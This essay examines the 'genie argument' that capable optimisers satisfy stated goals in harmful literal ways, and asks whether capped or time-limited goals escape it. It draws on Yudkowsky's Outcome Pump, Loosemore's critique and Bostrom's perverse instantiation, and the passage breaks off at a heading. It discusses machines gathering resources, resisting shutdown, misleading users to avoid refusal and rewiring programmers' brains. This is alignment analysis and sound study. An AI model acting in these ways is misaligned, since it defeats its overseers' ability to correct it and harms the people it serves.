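# The genie argument about literal-minded AI, and whether it applies to bounded goals

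## What the genie argument says and what counts as a bounded goal

The genie argument holds that a powerful AI that is very good at reaching whatever goal its makers state will satisfy the wording of that goal in ways they would hate, and that adding conditions to the wording only moves the harm somewhere else. It is named after folk tales in which a spirit grants a wish exactly as worded. Critics mostly accept the argument for open-ended goals, such as "make as many paperclips as possible", which more effort or resources can always satisfy further. They deny that it applies to bounded goals, such as "make one million paperclips", which have an explicit limit.

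Machines were compared to magic before the field of AI safety existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and nearly drowns before the master returns. Wiener observed that such stories assume magic is literal-minded, and he expected similar trouble from automatic machinery. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from a war game with badly chosen rules could win on points while losing the country. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, they had better be sure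 that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

One of Wiener's other examples is a bounded wish, though he did not point this out. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200, and soon afterwards his son's employer sends him exactly that sum as consolation for the son's death in the machinery. A cap on the number of bottles would have saved the factory owner, but limiting the wish to £200 did not protect the son, because the harm lay in how the money was obtained. A horror story is not evidence about machines. Whether a real optimiser would have any reason to reach a modest goal by terrible means depends on several separate claims.

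### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The stated goal omits some things that its makers care about.
2. The machine chooses its actions by their score on the stated goal alone. Knowing what the makers meant does not change the choice.
3. The machine searches very widely and takes the best-scoring action that it finds, however strange, instead of the first adequate one.
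4. The best-scoring actions do serious damage to some of the things that the goal omits.
5. The makers cannot step in before the damage happens.
6. A condition or limit added to the goal removes some harmful actions but leaves others that score at least as well as any harmless one.

The conclusion is that the machine will satisfy its goal as literally worded and harm its makers (from steps 1 to 5), and that it will still do so after they have added conditions and limits (from step 6).

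Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and premise 5 is Wiener's condition about speed. Premise 2 became contentious after 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrated the argument with an imaginary wish-granting machine called the Outcome Pump. Whether the argument applies to bounded goals depends mostly on premises 3, 4 and 6. Premise 4 is about the opportunities available to a given machine with a given goal, so it can be true of one goal and false of another.

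The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide public, calls the bad outcome "perverse instantiation". He also uses "genie" in a different sense, for an AI system that carries out one command and then waits for the next. In the genie argument, the word means only that a system is literal-minded, which could be true of a system with a single permanent goal and false of one that takes successive commands.

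### Utility, expected utility and shared means

Most versions of the argument model the machine as an expected utility maximiser, a concept from decision theory. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and the maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the function gives 1 to a delivered parcel and 0 to an undelivered one. A plan with a 90% chance of delivery then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and a plan with a 99% chance has 0.99. The maximiser prefers the second plan regardless of what else it involves. With a two-valued function like this one, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of success.

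No physical machine can evaluate every possible action, so the agent Nate Soares describes looks through the actions it has time for and takes one that scores relatively high. His description appears in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk he gave as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. There is also doubt about whether the model fits at all, which bears directly on premise 3. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, point out that humans do not obviously maximise any utility function, so human-level intelligence does not require it. They leave open whether superhuman intelligence would.

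A goal is bounded in amount if, beyond some point, more of the thing adds no value. This is also easy to confuse with having a bounded utility function. Suppose a robot that has delivered *n* parcels scores *n*/(*n* + 1). The score never reaches 1, so the function is bounded, but every further parcel raises the score, so the goal is still open-ended.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Burden et al. trace it to Steve Omohundro, who argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom later developed the idea under its present name. In a passage in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and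 to gain physical and computational resources because these help it succeed at its task. If the thesis is right, it fills in part of premise 4 by identifying the resources people also need, and their ability to turn the machine off, as the omitted things most at risk.

### Why omitted variables go to extremes

The rest of the case for premise 4 comes from a short remark in Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of these. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

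A delivery robot that has to cover 1,200 metres of pavement illustrates the mechanism. The customer and the people nearby care about its travel time, its speed (at most 6 metres per second) and the clearance it leaves around pedestrians (up to 2 metres). Each metre of clearance adds 150 metres of swerving, so the travel time in seconds is (1,200 + 150 × clearance) / speed. The score depends only on time, so *n* is three and *k* is one. A considerate run at 2 metres per second with a metre of clearance takes 675 seconds. The best-scoring run, at top speed with no clearance, takes 200. At top speed, a metre of clearance would add 25 seconds and a centimetre would add a quarter of a second. The robot doesn't leave even a centimetre, because nothing in the score offsets the added time.

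The general point has a counterpart in textbook mathematics. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the fundamental theorem of linear programming in "If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?" By this theorem, if a linear objective has a best value over a region with flat sides, it reaches that value at a corner.

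Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result for a whole class of cases. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the machine's score includes only some of them, and a shared constraint means that no attribute can rise forever without another falling. Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being). Human utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The score includes only the first two. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. If zero is the lowest possible value, the two scored attributes end at about 7.1 each and the other two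 at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start.

Omitted attributes provably end at their minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is scored, and get a higher score, so it would not have finished optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions for the loss to become arbitrarily large. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

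Every step relies on the score being strictly increasing, so that more of a scored attribute always raises it. A capped goal lacks this property, because once the machine has met the cap, lowering an omitted attribute cannot raise the score further. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes the same reservation about Russell's remark, which is plausible when a system drives the scored variables to unusual values but much less obvious when they only need to take ordinary ones. If the robot instead scores 1 when the parcel arrives within 15 minutes and 0 otherwise, the considerate and reckless runs both score 1, so the score gives no reason to prefer the reckless one.

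That tie depends on the journey time being certain. Suppose there is a random delay averaging one minute, exponentially distributed so that long delays are rare but always possible. The considerate run then has about a 97.6% probability of arriving on time, and the reckless run about 99.999%, so an expected utility maximiser chooses the reckless run. At top speed, it would still give up the whole metre of clearance to raise the probability of arriving on time by about four in a million. The goal is capped, but a higher probability of reaching it is always better, which is the condition the theorem needed.

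Uncertainty can also make extreme settings less likely. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that they are likely only when the system knows its environment perfectly. This is partly right. If hitting a pedestrian would delay the robot, and it is unsure how people will move, it will leave them some room. But it will leave only as much room as it needs to arrive on time, which may be less than the pedestrians want. Russell is therefore right to say that systems "often" choose extreme settings, rather than always.

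### Six things a bound can limit

"Bounded goal" covers several kinds of limit, and they fail in different places.

| What the bound limits | Example for the robot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One parcel, with no credit for a second | How the parcel gets there, and how much effort goes into making sure |
| Time | Nothing after noon counts | Everything the robot does before noon, including lasting effects |
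| Cost | At most £2 of electricity | Any resource that the budget does not count |
| Side effects | Lost points for changes beyond the delivery | Changes that the measure misses |
| Required probability of success | Any plan with a 95% chance of arriving on time will do | Which of those plans the robot takes |
| Search effort | Compare ten ordinary routes, then go | Harm that ordinary routes already do |

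Capping how much of a product an AI should make removes only its reason to make more. Bruce Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), mention an AI agent that got its user a place in a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. One place in one class is about as small as a goal can be. The agent did harm without needing great resources, but the harm was also small. The case therefore supports the claim that capped goals can go wrong, but not the claim that they go catastrophically wrong.

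A time limit can be a deadline for success, like the robot's 15 minutes, which can reward haste. It can also be a horizon after which nothing counts, which removes the reason to gather resources for the distant future. Neither guarantees that the machine will behave well in the meantime. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who can switch the machine off at regular intervals and who assumes the worst about how it operates. That person's best policy is to switch it off immediately, because over any running time, however short, the machine could cause a huge loss in an omitted attribute to get a tiny gain in a scored one. If the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with human reaction times, a person who keeps updating the score can secure steady gains.

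The limit on side effects fares best in their model. If the machine holds every omitted attribute exactly where it was, then any gain in the score is a gain for people, and the problem disappears. They add that this is hard to arrange in practice, since the attributes in question are numerous and nobody has a list of them. (A list would have allowed the designers to put them in the score.)

Soares's talk divides the problem of giving an AI a limited task into three research problems. "Mild optimisation" is the attempt to formalise not trying too hard, "conservatism" means avoiding bizarre strategies, and "impact measures" would penalise large unforeseen consequences. Mild optimisation corresponds to the limit on search effort, and impact measures to the limit on side effects. Conservatism has no row in the table because it restricts the type of plan rather than a quantity, although a robot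 that considers only ordinary routes is already partly conservative.

### Limits in the goal and limits on the optimiser

Five of the limits in the table can be part of the machine's goal, while a limit on search effort concerns how hard the machine pursues that goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses *g* for the agent's value function and *k* for its optimising power. (This *k* is unrelated to Russell's.) At *k* = 0, the agent does not change the probabilities of different outcomes. As *k* grows, probability concentrates on the outcomes with the highest *g*.

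Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a collision. The agent's function, *g*, gives the first three settings the same values but gives the collision 1.0. In one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues define, the probability of each outcome is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by *e* to the power *k* × *g*. If the four settings start out equally likely, the probability of a collision is 25% at *k* = 0, about 31% at *k* = 1, 70% at *k* = 10 and over 99.99% at *k* = 100. The expected value for people falls from 0.50 to 0.49, then to 0.26, then to almost 0, while *g* stays the same and never exceeds 1.

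Cross and colleagues also prove that when no outcome is perfect in human eyes, an error about a single outcome is enough for a catastrophic *g* to exist. The error required grows with the number of outcomes people regard as perfect. If 30 outcomes in 100 are perfect, the agent's function has to be wrong about at least 31. This is mildly encouraging for tasks with many fully acceptable results, but the theorem covers only whether a catastrophic function exists, not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions. The literature review in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats limiting optimisation power as its own line of work.

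A required probability of success can be a stopping rule or part of the goal. If it is a stopping rule, the robot stops searching at the first plan it finds with a 95% chance of success. If the goal instead awards "1 point if the chance is at least 95%", a maximiser still has a reason to keep checking that its estimate of the chance is correct.

The phrase "a robot with a limited task" can describe two different machines. One has the 15-minute deadline written into its score and searches without restraint for the plan most likely to meet it. On the figures above, it brushes past pedestrians at full speed. The other has the original open-ended score, where faster is always better, but it compares only ten ordinary pavement routes and takes the quickest, so its delivery is brisk and unremarkable. Critics who say that limited tasks are safe may be thinking of the second machine, while defenders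 of the genie argument who say that limits do not help are thinking of the first, and each side is right about the machine it has in mind.

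## The Outcome Pump and the dispute over machines that know what was meant, 2007 to 2015

Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in November 2007. In it he criticized the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to word wishes so carefully that a malicious genie could find no loophole. Version 1.1 of their wish for immortality specifies, among much else, a body that heals three standard deviations faster than average and never suffers a disabling illness for more than ten days in a row. Yudkowsky thought the effort was futile even if the genie is not malicious.

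He sorted genies into three kinds: those that can safely be told to do whatever their user ought to wish for, those for which every wish is dangerous, and those without much power or intelligence. His example is of the second kind. He did not return to the third, although a capable machine built to search less hard might belong there.

### The pump and the burning building

The Outcome Pump is a small time machine that restarts time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its user only ever experiences the run that it doesn't restart, so the chosen outcome seems simply to happen, by some route that the laws of physics allow. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. The rule is then:

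chance with the pump ∝ chance without the pump × (1 − reset probability)

If the Outcome Pump resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1. A user who wants as much money as possible but doesn't know the machine's limits makes the reset probability fall as the sum rises. Yudkowsky's figures are 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes the $100 outcome ten times as likely to avoid a reset. The optimiser that Cross and colleagues apply to the railway switches reweights outcomes in the same way.

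In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't accept English, but it has scanners and can match patterns, so he shows it a photograph of her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air.

The pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, so the pump should avoid outcomes that would upset the user enough to press it. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him and kills him. The button removes futures in which he presses it, but not futures he would regret in which he dies before he can press it.

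Yudkowsky then lets the user try again with a patch that makes the Pump almost certain to reset any future that scatters the building's materials too widely. This time, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A fuller wish in the style of the Wish Project would define "mother" and "building", and rule out explosions, crumbling the walls until the building no longer has an outside, and waiting until a rescue worker carries out the body. Each clause adds the user's judgment of one possible course of events, so the wish grows towards a list of his judgments on all of them. According to Yudkowsky, the user's mistake is to foresee that an explosion would kill his mother and then forbid the explosion instead of her death.

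The original wish sounds safe because people never consider plans that they would hate. Yudkowsky compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who expected that selection for small groups would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the animals cannibalized one another, mostly immature females. The theorists had not thought of this solution because it was too repellent.

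Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In his view, the only safe genie shares all of its user's criteria of judgement, and such a genie needs no wish because it can simply do what the user should have wished for.

### What the two accidents have in common

The explosion in this story is enough to establish that the wish has terrible solutions. The story doesn't establish two further claims that readers can easily take from it: that every finite set of patches leaves some terrible solutions, and that every strong optimiser will choose one.

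Yudkowsky would reject the claim about patches if "finite" were taken literally. He grants that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, and in a later comment he put its length somewhere between a hundred and a billion bits, so a long enough list would work. He means that nobody could write the list by hand, and his examples are persuasive. Most people would accept the death of the family dog, run over after it went to alert a fireman, to save their mother. They would be less sure about accepting the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a fugue by Bach. No short wish ranks all of these cases as the person making it would.

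But a wish can turn out well even if it doesn't rank every case correctly. Several commenters under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* make versions of this point. One says that a wish needs to contain only the values that matter more to the user than the wish itself, since the user would happily sacrifice the rest. The preferences that are hardest to work out also tend to have the least at stake. Another commenter compares a lifespan of 200 years and a 20% chance of a painful death with 201 years and a 21% chance. A genie might easily misjudge which of these someone prefers, but the mistake would hardly matter. It is obvious, by contrast, that nobody who asks for long life wants to become a colony of fungus.

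Yudkowsky answers that nobody can tell in advance which values will matter on a given path through events, "especially if you wish for something longer-term or wider-range" than this rescue. This is reasonable, and it implies that the danger grows with the scope of the wish.

Whether a safe genie needs the user's whole morality depends on what "safe" means. It does if the result must be as good as the user could have chosen for himself, but much less will do if the result need only be unlikely to be worse than making no wish. Someone whose mother is about to burn to death would be grateful to get her back with a crushed foot. Yudkowsky himself remarks that being rescued by a giant purple monster would be traumatic, but better than being roasted alive.

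The remaining claim is that every strong optimiser will choose a terrible solution. The two accidents look alike but have different causes. The goal is open-ended, and each further metre between the mother and the building lowers the probability of a reset, so an explosion that throws her far away scores well. A fall from a second-storey window scores poorly for distance because it leaves her close to the building. It happens because people do fall from burning buildings and nothing in the wish requires her to live.

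### A capped version of the wish

A wish for the mother to be "outside, alive, within ten minutes" deals with both causes. It is bounded in amount, because extra distance earns no credit, and in time, because it has a deadline. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much difference this makes. Under the two distance wishes, a future is ten times as likely to escape a reset for every additional ten metres between the mother and the building's centre. Under the capped wish, a reset is almost certain unless she is out and alive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested the burst dam.

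| What happens within ten minutes | Without the pump | Distance wish | Distance wish, no explosions | Capped wish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is still inside | 90% | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 0% |
| She gets out unharmed (30 metres) | 6% | 0.6% | 33% | 75% |
| She gets out alive but badly hurt (30 metres) | 2% | 0.2% | 11% | 25% |
| She dies in a fall (20 metres) | 2% | 0.02% | 1% | 0% |
| A dam bursts and the flood carries off her body (100 metres) | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 55% | 0% |
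| The building explodes and throws her body clear (100 metres) | 1 in a million | 98% | 0% | 0% |

Without the pump, an unharmed escape is 60,000 times as likely as the explosion. But the explosion takes her 70 metres further, so the pump multiplies its relative chance by ten million and makes it by far the more likely of the two. After the patch, the flood takes the explosion's place. This is how Yudkowsky expects patches to fail. In this example they fail because the score is still open-ended, so some rare event nearly always carries her further than the one the user has just ruled out.

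The regret button fails for a related reason. Suppose only one explosion in a thousand leaves the user unable to press it. The button then divides the explosion's weight by a thousand, and the probability of an explosion falls from 98% to about 11%. But if the weight grew tenfold with every five metres instead of every ten, an explosion would be more than a million times as likely as an escape, even with the button. An open-ended score can always outweigh a fixed penalty if it is steep enough. Under the capped wish, all successful outcomes score the same, so a higher score cannot offset the penalty.

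With the capped wish, the pump can make a disaster at most 1/*p* times as likely as it was, where *p* is the chance that the wish would have come true without the pump. This is because restarting every failure multiplies the chance of each successful outcome by 1/*p*. Here *p* is 8%, so the limit is 12.5 times. A flood that swept the mother out alive and drowned a town downstream would satisfy the wish, but if its chance was one in a billion without the pump, it would be one in 80 million with it. The remaining harms are mostly those of ordinary rescues, such as burns and broken legs.

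This supports a commenter's argument that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe. It also shows when a cap on amount stops helping. If no help is coming and *p* is one in a billion, the pump can make a disaster up to a billion times as likely. Tightening the deadline has the same effect, so a time limit can make a wish more extreme even though it sounds like a restriction. The commenter contrasts getting the mother 100 metres away within twenty minutes, which probably saves her, with getting her there within five seconds, which might well take an explosion.

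Scanner errors set another limit. Suppose the scanners wrongly report a living woman outside the building one time in a million. If a real rescue has only a one-in-a-billion chance, the pump will produce a false report about a thousand times as often as a rescue. The cap doesn't change this, because a false report satisfies a capped wish as well as an open-ended one.

A weaker pump would avoid most of these problems. If a failed rescue triggered a reset 99.9% of the time instead of almost always, the mother would still get out alive in about 99% of cases when *p* is 8%. When *p* is one in a million, she would get out only about once in a thousand times. The pump would therefore be effective when an ordinary rescue is possible and do almost nothing when only a freak event would succeed. This change limits the strength of the optimiser without changing the wish.

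### What the pump chooses from

These figures assume that the chances "without the pump" are everyday ones, and commenters under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* disagree about whether they are. The commenter who relies on prior probabilities points out that people get out of burning buildings much more often than buildings explode and hurl them out. Others answer that a physical device would draw on the randomness in physics, which need not match anyone's sense of what usually happens. Suppose physics almost completely determines the next five minutes, and no rescuer is on the way. A rescue and an explosion would then both require an extremely rare quantum event, and the pump would produce whichever needed the smaller change. Heating a small region of gas just enough to set off a chain reaction might need a smaller change than getting a fire engine to arrive early. Others suspect that altering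 a firefighter's decision or corrupting the pump's own sensors would need an even smaller one.

One participant concluded that if a machine samples from a bizarre distribution and gets bizarre results, the machine is at fault, not the wish. The reply was that a powerful AI's options may be just as bizarre. Nobody settled this, and the story can't, because it never specifies the distribution. The disagreement does show that the same wish can be harmless or lethal depending on how the machine searches. This is premise 3 of the genie argument, which the example assumes rather than supports.

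The capped wish is fairly safe in a pump that samples from everyday events, but it may still be dangerous in an expected utility maximiser. The pump draws one future from all those in which the mother gets out, and ordinary rescues vastly outnumber strange ones. A maximiser that scores only her rescue picks the plan most likely to achieve it. If firefighters have a 95% chance of getting her out alive, and demolishing the occupied house next door to reach her has a 97% chance, the maximiser will always demolish the house for the extra two percentage points. The delivery robot gave up a metre of clearance for a much smaller gain.

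### How exact a goal has to be

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a more general argument for the idea that a goal must match human values exactly. Among familiar options, a true utility function and a slightly wrong one agree fairly well, so a high score on one is evidence of a high score on the other. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger space, where the two scores may no longer be related. If they are completely unrelated there, the best option by the wrong function is, on average, no better than a random point in that space. The outcome is then worthless to someone who sees no value in a random arrangement of matter and energy. Researchers call this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

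Carlsmith does not think this is "any kind of airtight argument" that a utility function under extreme and unchecked optimisation has to be exactly right, though he thinks all the talk of hidden complexity and King Midas can easily give that impression. A proper argument would have to explain when and why the connection breaks down, and he says this needs much more work.

Carlsmith also applies the argument to human beings. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which people have wonderful experiences inside simulated worlds, while Yudkowsky has cited losing contact with reality as a single change that would destroy the future's value. Carlsmith argues that if small differences in values are always ruinous under enough optimisation, then people given the same power as a misaligned AI would be just as dangerous to one another. One possible reply is that people's selfish wants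 "saturate", so that beyond some point they care little about having more. He then asks why the AI's values shouldn't be made to saturate too, which would be a bound on amount, but he leaves the question open.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay raised a similar worry about the supposedly safe genie. Tastiness was a fair guide to healthiness until manufacturers learned to design food. A genie that applied all of a person's own criteria to a far wider range of options might likewise find some that scored well but lacked whatever had made those criteria worth following. Sharing the user's whole morality may therefore not be enough to make a genie safe, and the capped wish suggests that it isn't always necessary. In both cases the trouble comes from how far the search goes beyond ordinary options, and the capped wish limits this by multiplying the chance of any outcome in the burning building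 by only 12.5.

### A wish that relies on the user's judgement

Some readers tried to avoid writing down any values. One suggested making a reset the default and letting time continue only when a satisfied user types a long password. This fixes one important flaw in the regret button, which fails if a falling beam kills the user before he can press it. With the password, his death leads to a reset.

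The wish is very short, and it covers the dog, the murderer and the fugue because the user can consider all of them before he types. The loopholes are events that make him type for some other reason. Commenters thought of an odd kind of stroke, an opponent with a gun, and a spontaneous change in his brain that makes him hate his mother. These are all much less likely than an ordinary rescue, but they would become the most likely ways to satisfy the wish if an ordinary rescue were impossible. Another suggestion was therefore to add a random source that sometimes lets time continue anyway. If it does so one time in a million, and the gunman has a one in a billion chance of appearing, then when an ordinary rescue is impossible, the random source lets time continue about a thousand times as often as a gunman appears.

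Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this system still includes a human morality, in the user's head. But the user doesn't have to write it down, which was supposed to be the impossible part. The more serious weakness is that the user can judge only what he sees before he types. That may be good enough for a rescue that is over in ten minutes, but it would be a poor way to choose an economic policy, whose worst effects might take twenty years to appear.

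### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so its user can't appeal to its common sense. Critics objected that a superintelligent AI, unlike the pump, would understand what was meant. Jiro, commenting on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argued that an AI that doesn't know that "make paperclips" means "make paperclips without killing anyone" isn't superintelligent, and that if it does know, its makers can program it to make paperclips in the way they mean. In a 2024 note, after language models had reopened the dispute, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay had never been about what an AI could understand.

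Loosemore (2014) gives the fullest version of the objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to a scenario in which an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore asks what happens when the programmers object. They tell the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design fault which makes it act against their intentions is one such error, and that the drip is the result. For the scenario to continue, the machine has to reply that it doesn't care.

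Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A system that follows it may hold uncertain beliefs, but once it reaches a conclusion, it cannot consider that its reasoning may have been foolish. Yet a superintelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. Loosemore argues that no coherent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question, least of all one clever enough to be unstoppable.

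He blames a particular picture of AI, in which a central store of logical statements includes explicit goals and a utility function rates states of the world. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", is closer to a neural network. Large numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so the system's motives depend on a lot of context rather than on any single line of code. He observes that nobody had built a logical system with general human-level ability, whereas about seven billion people were working examples of the swarm type. He also predicts that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm.

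Defenders of the genie argument had answered this objection by 2013. They replied that a machine can know exactly what its makers meant without that knowledge affecting what it pursues, because intelligence improves its understanding of the world, including human wishes, but does not change the standard by which it ranks outcomes.

This reply largely succeeds against Loosemore's paper. The nanny in the story makes no factual mistake, since it correctly predicts the programmers' horror and correctly judges that the drip produces the highest score. Their protest is good evidence that they wrote the wrong score, but the machine still ranks its plans by that score. Doubts about its own reasoning would give it grounds to recheck whether the drip maximises pleasure, but not to adopt a different goal. With a capped goal, the same doubts might even make it work harder, since it could never be quite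 certain that it had finished. The prediction about rebuilding also fails, because the machine would judge the new design by its present score, and a design that abandoned the drip would do badly.

The seven billion examples don't help much either. Confidence tricksters are swarm intelligences by Loosemore's definition, and they understand very well what their victims want. His point about context has some force, though, because a system with thousands of competing motives might never pursue one simple measure to an extreme. Premise 3 would then be false of that system, whether or not it cared what anyone meant.

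### When a goal is a guess about what people want

Loosemore's objection is much stronger against a different design, in which the stated measure is only the machine's best guess about what its programmers want. Suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability that by "happiness" they meant pleasant sensations and a 10% probability that they meant a good life. The drip is worth 100 on the first reading and 0 on the second, while improving ordinary life is worth 60 on both. The drip's expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, compared with 60 for improving ordinary life, so the machine chooses the drip.

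Now suppose the programmers object, which they would almost certainly do if they had meant a good life, but only once in a hundred times if they had meant pleasant sensations. The odds in favour of pleasant sensations fall from 9:1 to 9:100, a probability of about 8%. The expected value of the drip drops to about 8, so the machine abandons it. If it continued, it would fail by its own standard, as Loosemore says of the nanny. A machine whose goal is simply pleasant sensations would value the drip at 100 and ordinary improvement at 60 both before and after the protest.

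The machine with the uncertain goal also has a reason to ask before it acts. If the programmers' answer were completely reliable, it would choose the drip in the 90% of cases where they meant that and ordinary improvement in the rest. Its expected value would be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, compared with 90 if it didn't ask.

In an exchange that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky criticised a proposal by Bill Hibbard by imagining an AI that learns to recognise smiling human faces and later, with far more power, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that this AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a person. In 2011, Yudkowsky accused his critics of imagining a ghost in the machine, a separate agent that reads the AI's code and corrects the mistakes. He agreed that code for checking the programmers'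 intentions was an extremely good idea, but warned that programmers could get this code wrong too. If it told the AI to maximise their satisfaction with its code, the AI might best comply by rewiring their brains.

Loosemore is baffled that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. He and Yudkowsky have different instructions in mind. Yudkowsky's example is a quantity to maximise, which rewiring does increase, while Loosemore's is a rule about the order of events, which rewiring breaks. A machine that treats its goal as a guess about what the programmer meant would lack one motive for rewiring him, because a "yes" from him afterwards would be no evidence of what he originally meant. This holds only if its makers have correctly specified what counts as evidence of his meaning, and Yudkowsky's warning applies to that specification as much as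 to any other code.

### Making "what I meant" the goal

Jiro proposed saying "do what I mean, to the best of your knowledge". The immediate reply was that saying these words does not program the machine. A spoken instruction affects a machine only if its existing code makes it respond to instructions in that way. Someone therefore has to write code that works out what people mean and acts on it, and naming a procedure "do what I mean" does not ensure that it does so.

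The best argument on this side is that the makers have to choose the machine's goal early, before it understands people well. They cannot ask the later version how to write the code it will develop from, and by the time it understands their intentions perfectly, it is already pursuing whatever they managed to specify. "Meaning" also may not be one thing that a single procedure can extract from a brain, and even a machine that interprets every sentence correctly needs some standard for what counts as acting on that sentence. On this view, getting the machine to act on what people mean could be as hard as getting it to pursue what they value.

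One commenter under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* proposed that the AI should first learn as much as possible while affecting the world as little as possible, and then ask for new goals. Its makers would then tell it to adopt whatever goals they would most want it to adopt. The first stage is a bounded task with a limit on side effects, and critics objected to that limit. The AI might destroy itself to avoid affecting anyone, or kill everyone now to prevent larger disturbances later. On some models of physics, all of its actions would affect the atoms in human bodies about equally, so the limit would not rule anything out. One critic thought that even permission to request web pages would defeat the limit, presumably because a request can alter the computer that receives it.

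Another commenter thought that these objections assumed too much, because they start with a complete agent and then try to restrain it. Real software has parts, and the part that builds a model of the world can run without any part that searches for actions. That part needs no instruction to leave the world alone, because it doesn't choose actions. This is a better answer than any refinement of the rule about side effects, and it makes the timing argument depend on how people build AI. The timing argument is strong if a system can understand people only once it can also resist correction. But if engineers can build a system that understands people before they build one that can resist them, they can try to make its understanding part of its goal.

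Jiro also suggested questioning the genie before letting it act. A user who doesn't follow the method can still understand the result, such as "everyone in the building will be dead". A genie that is merely clueless has no motive to conceal this, so the user can refuse. But a genie that scores outcomes only by whether they fulfil the wish, and can predict the refusal, has a motive to mislead, because a refusal would lower its score and a misleading answer would not. Questioning also gets harder as the consequences spread. A plan for getting one person out of one building is fairly easy to review, but one that will change a whole society in subtle ways is much harder.

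If anyone succeeded in making "what I meant" the goal, that goal would include the limits on most requests. A man who asks for help getting his mother out of a fire does not mean that the helper should demolish an occupied house to raise the chance of success from 95% to 97%, or spend the following year checking that she is really outside. He wouldn't think to mention either limit. A machine that pursued his meaning would respect both without being told, whereas one that merely knew his meaning would be held back only by the limits someone had written into its goal.

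## Bostrom's perverse instantiation and the goal of one million paperclips, from 2014

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what a machine would do if its only constraint were the goal its makers had written. He assumes that it has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody can stop it, so he grants premise 5 of the genie argument from the start. Two of the disasters he describes bear on bounded goals. In perverse instantiation, the machine satisfies the goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. In infrastructure profusion, it turns large parts of the world into infrastructure for pursuing the goal. Infrastructure profusion is a separate argument because it doesn't depend on the goal being badly worded, as perverse instantiation does.

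### From smiles to electrodes

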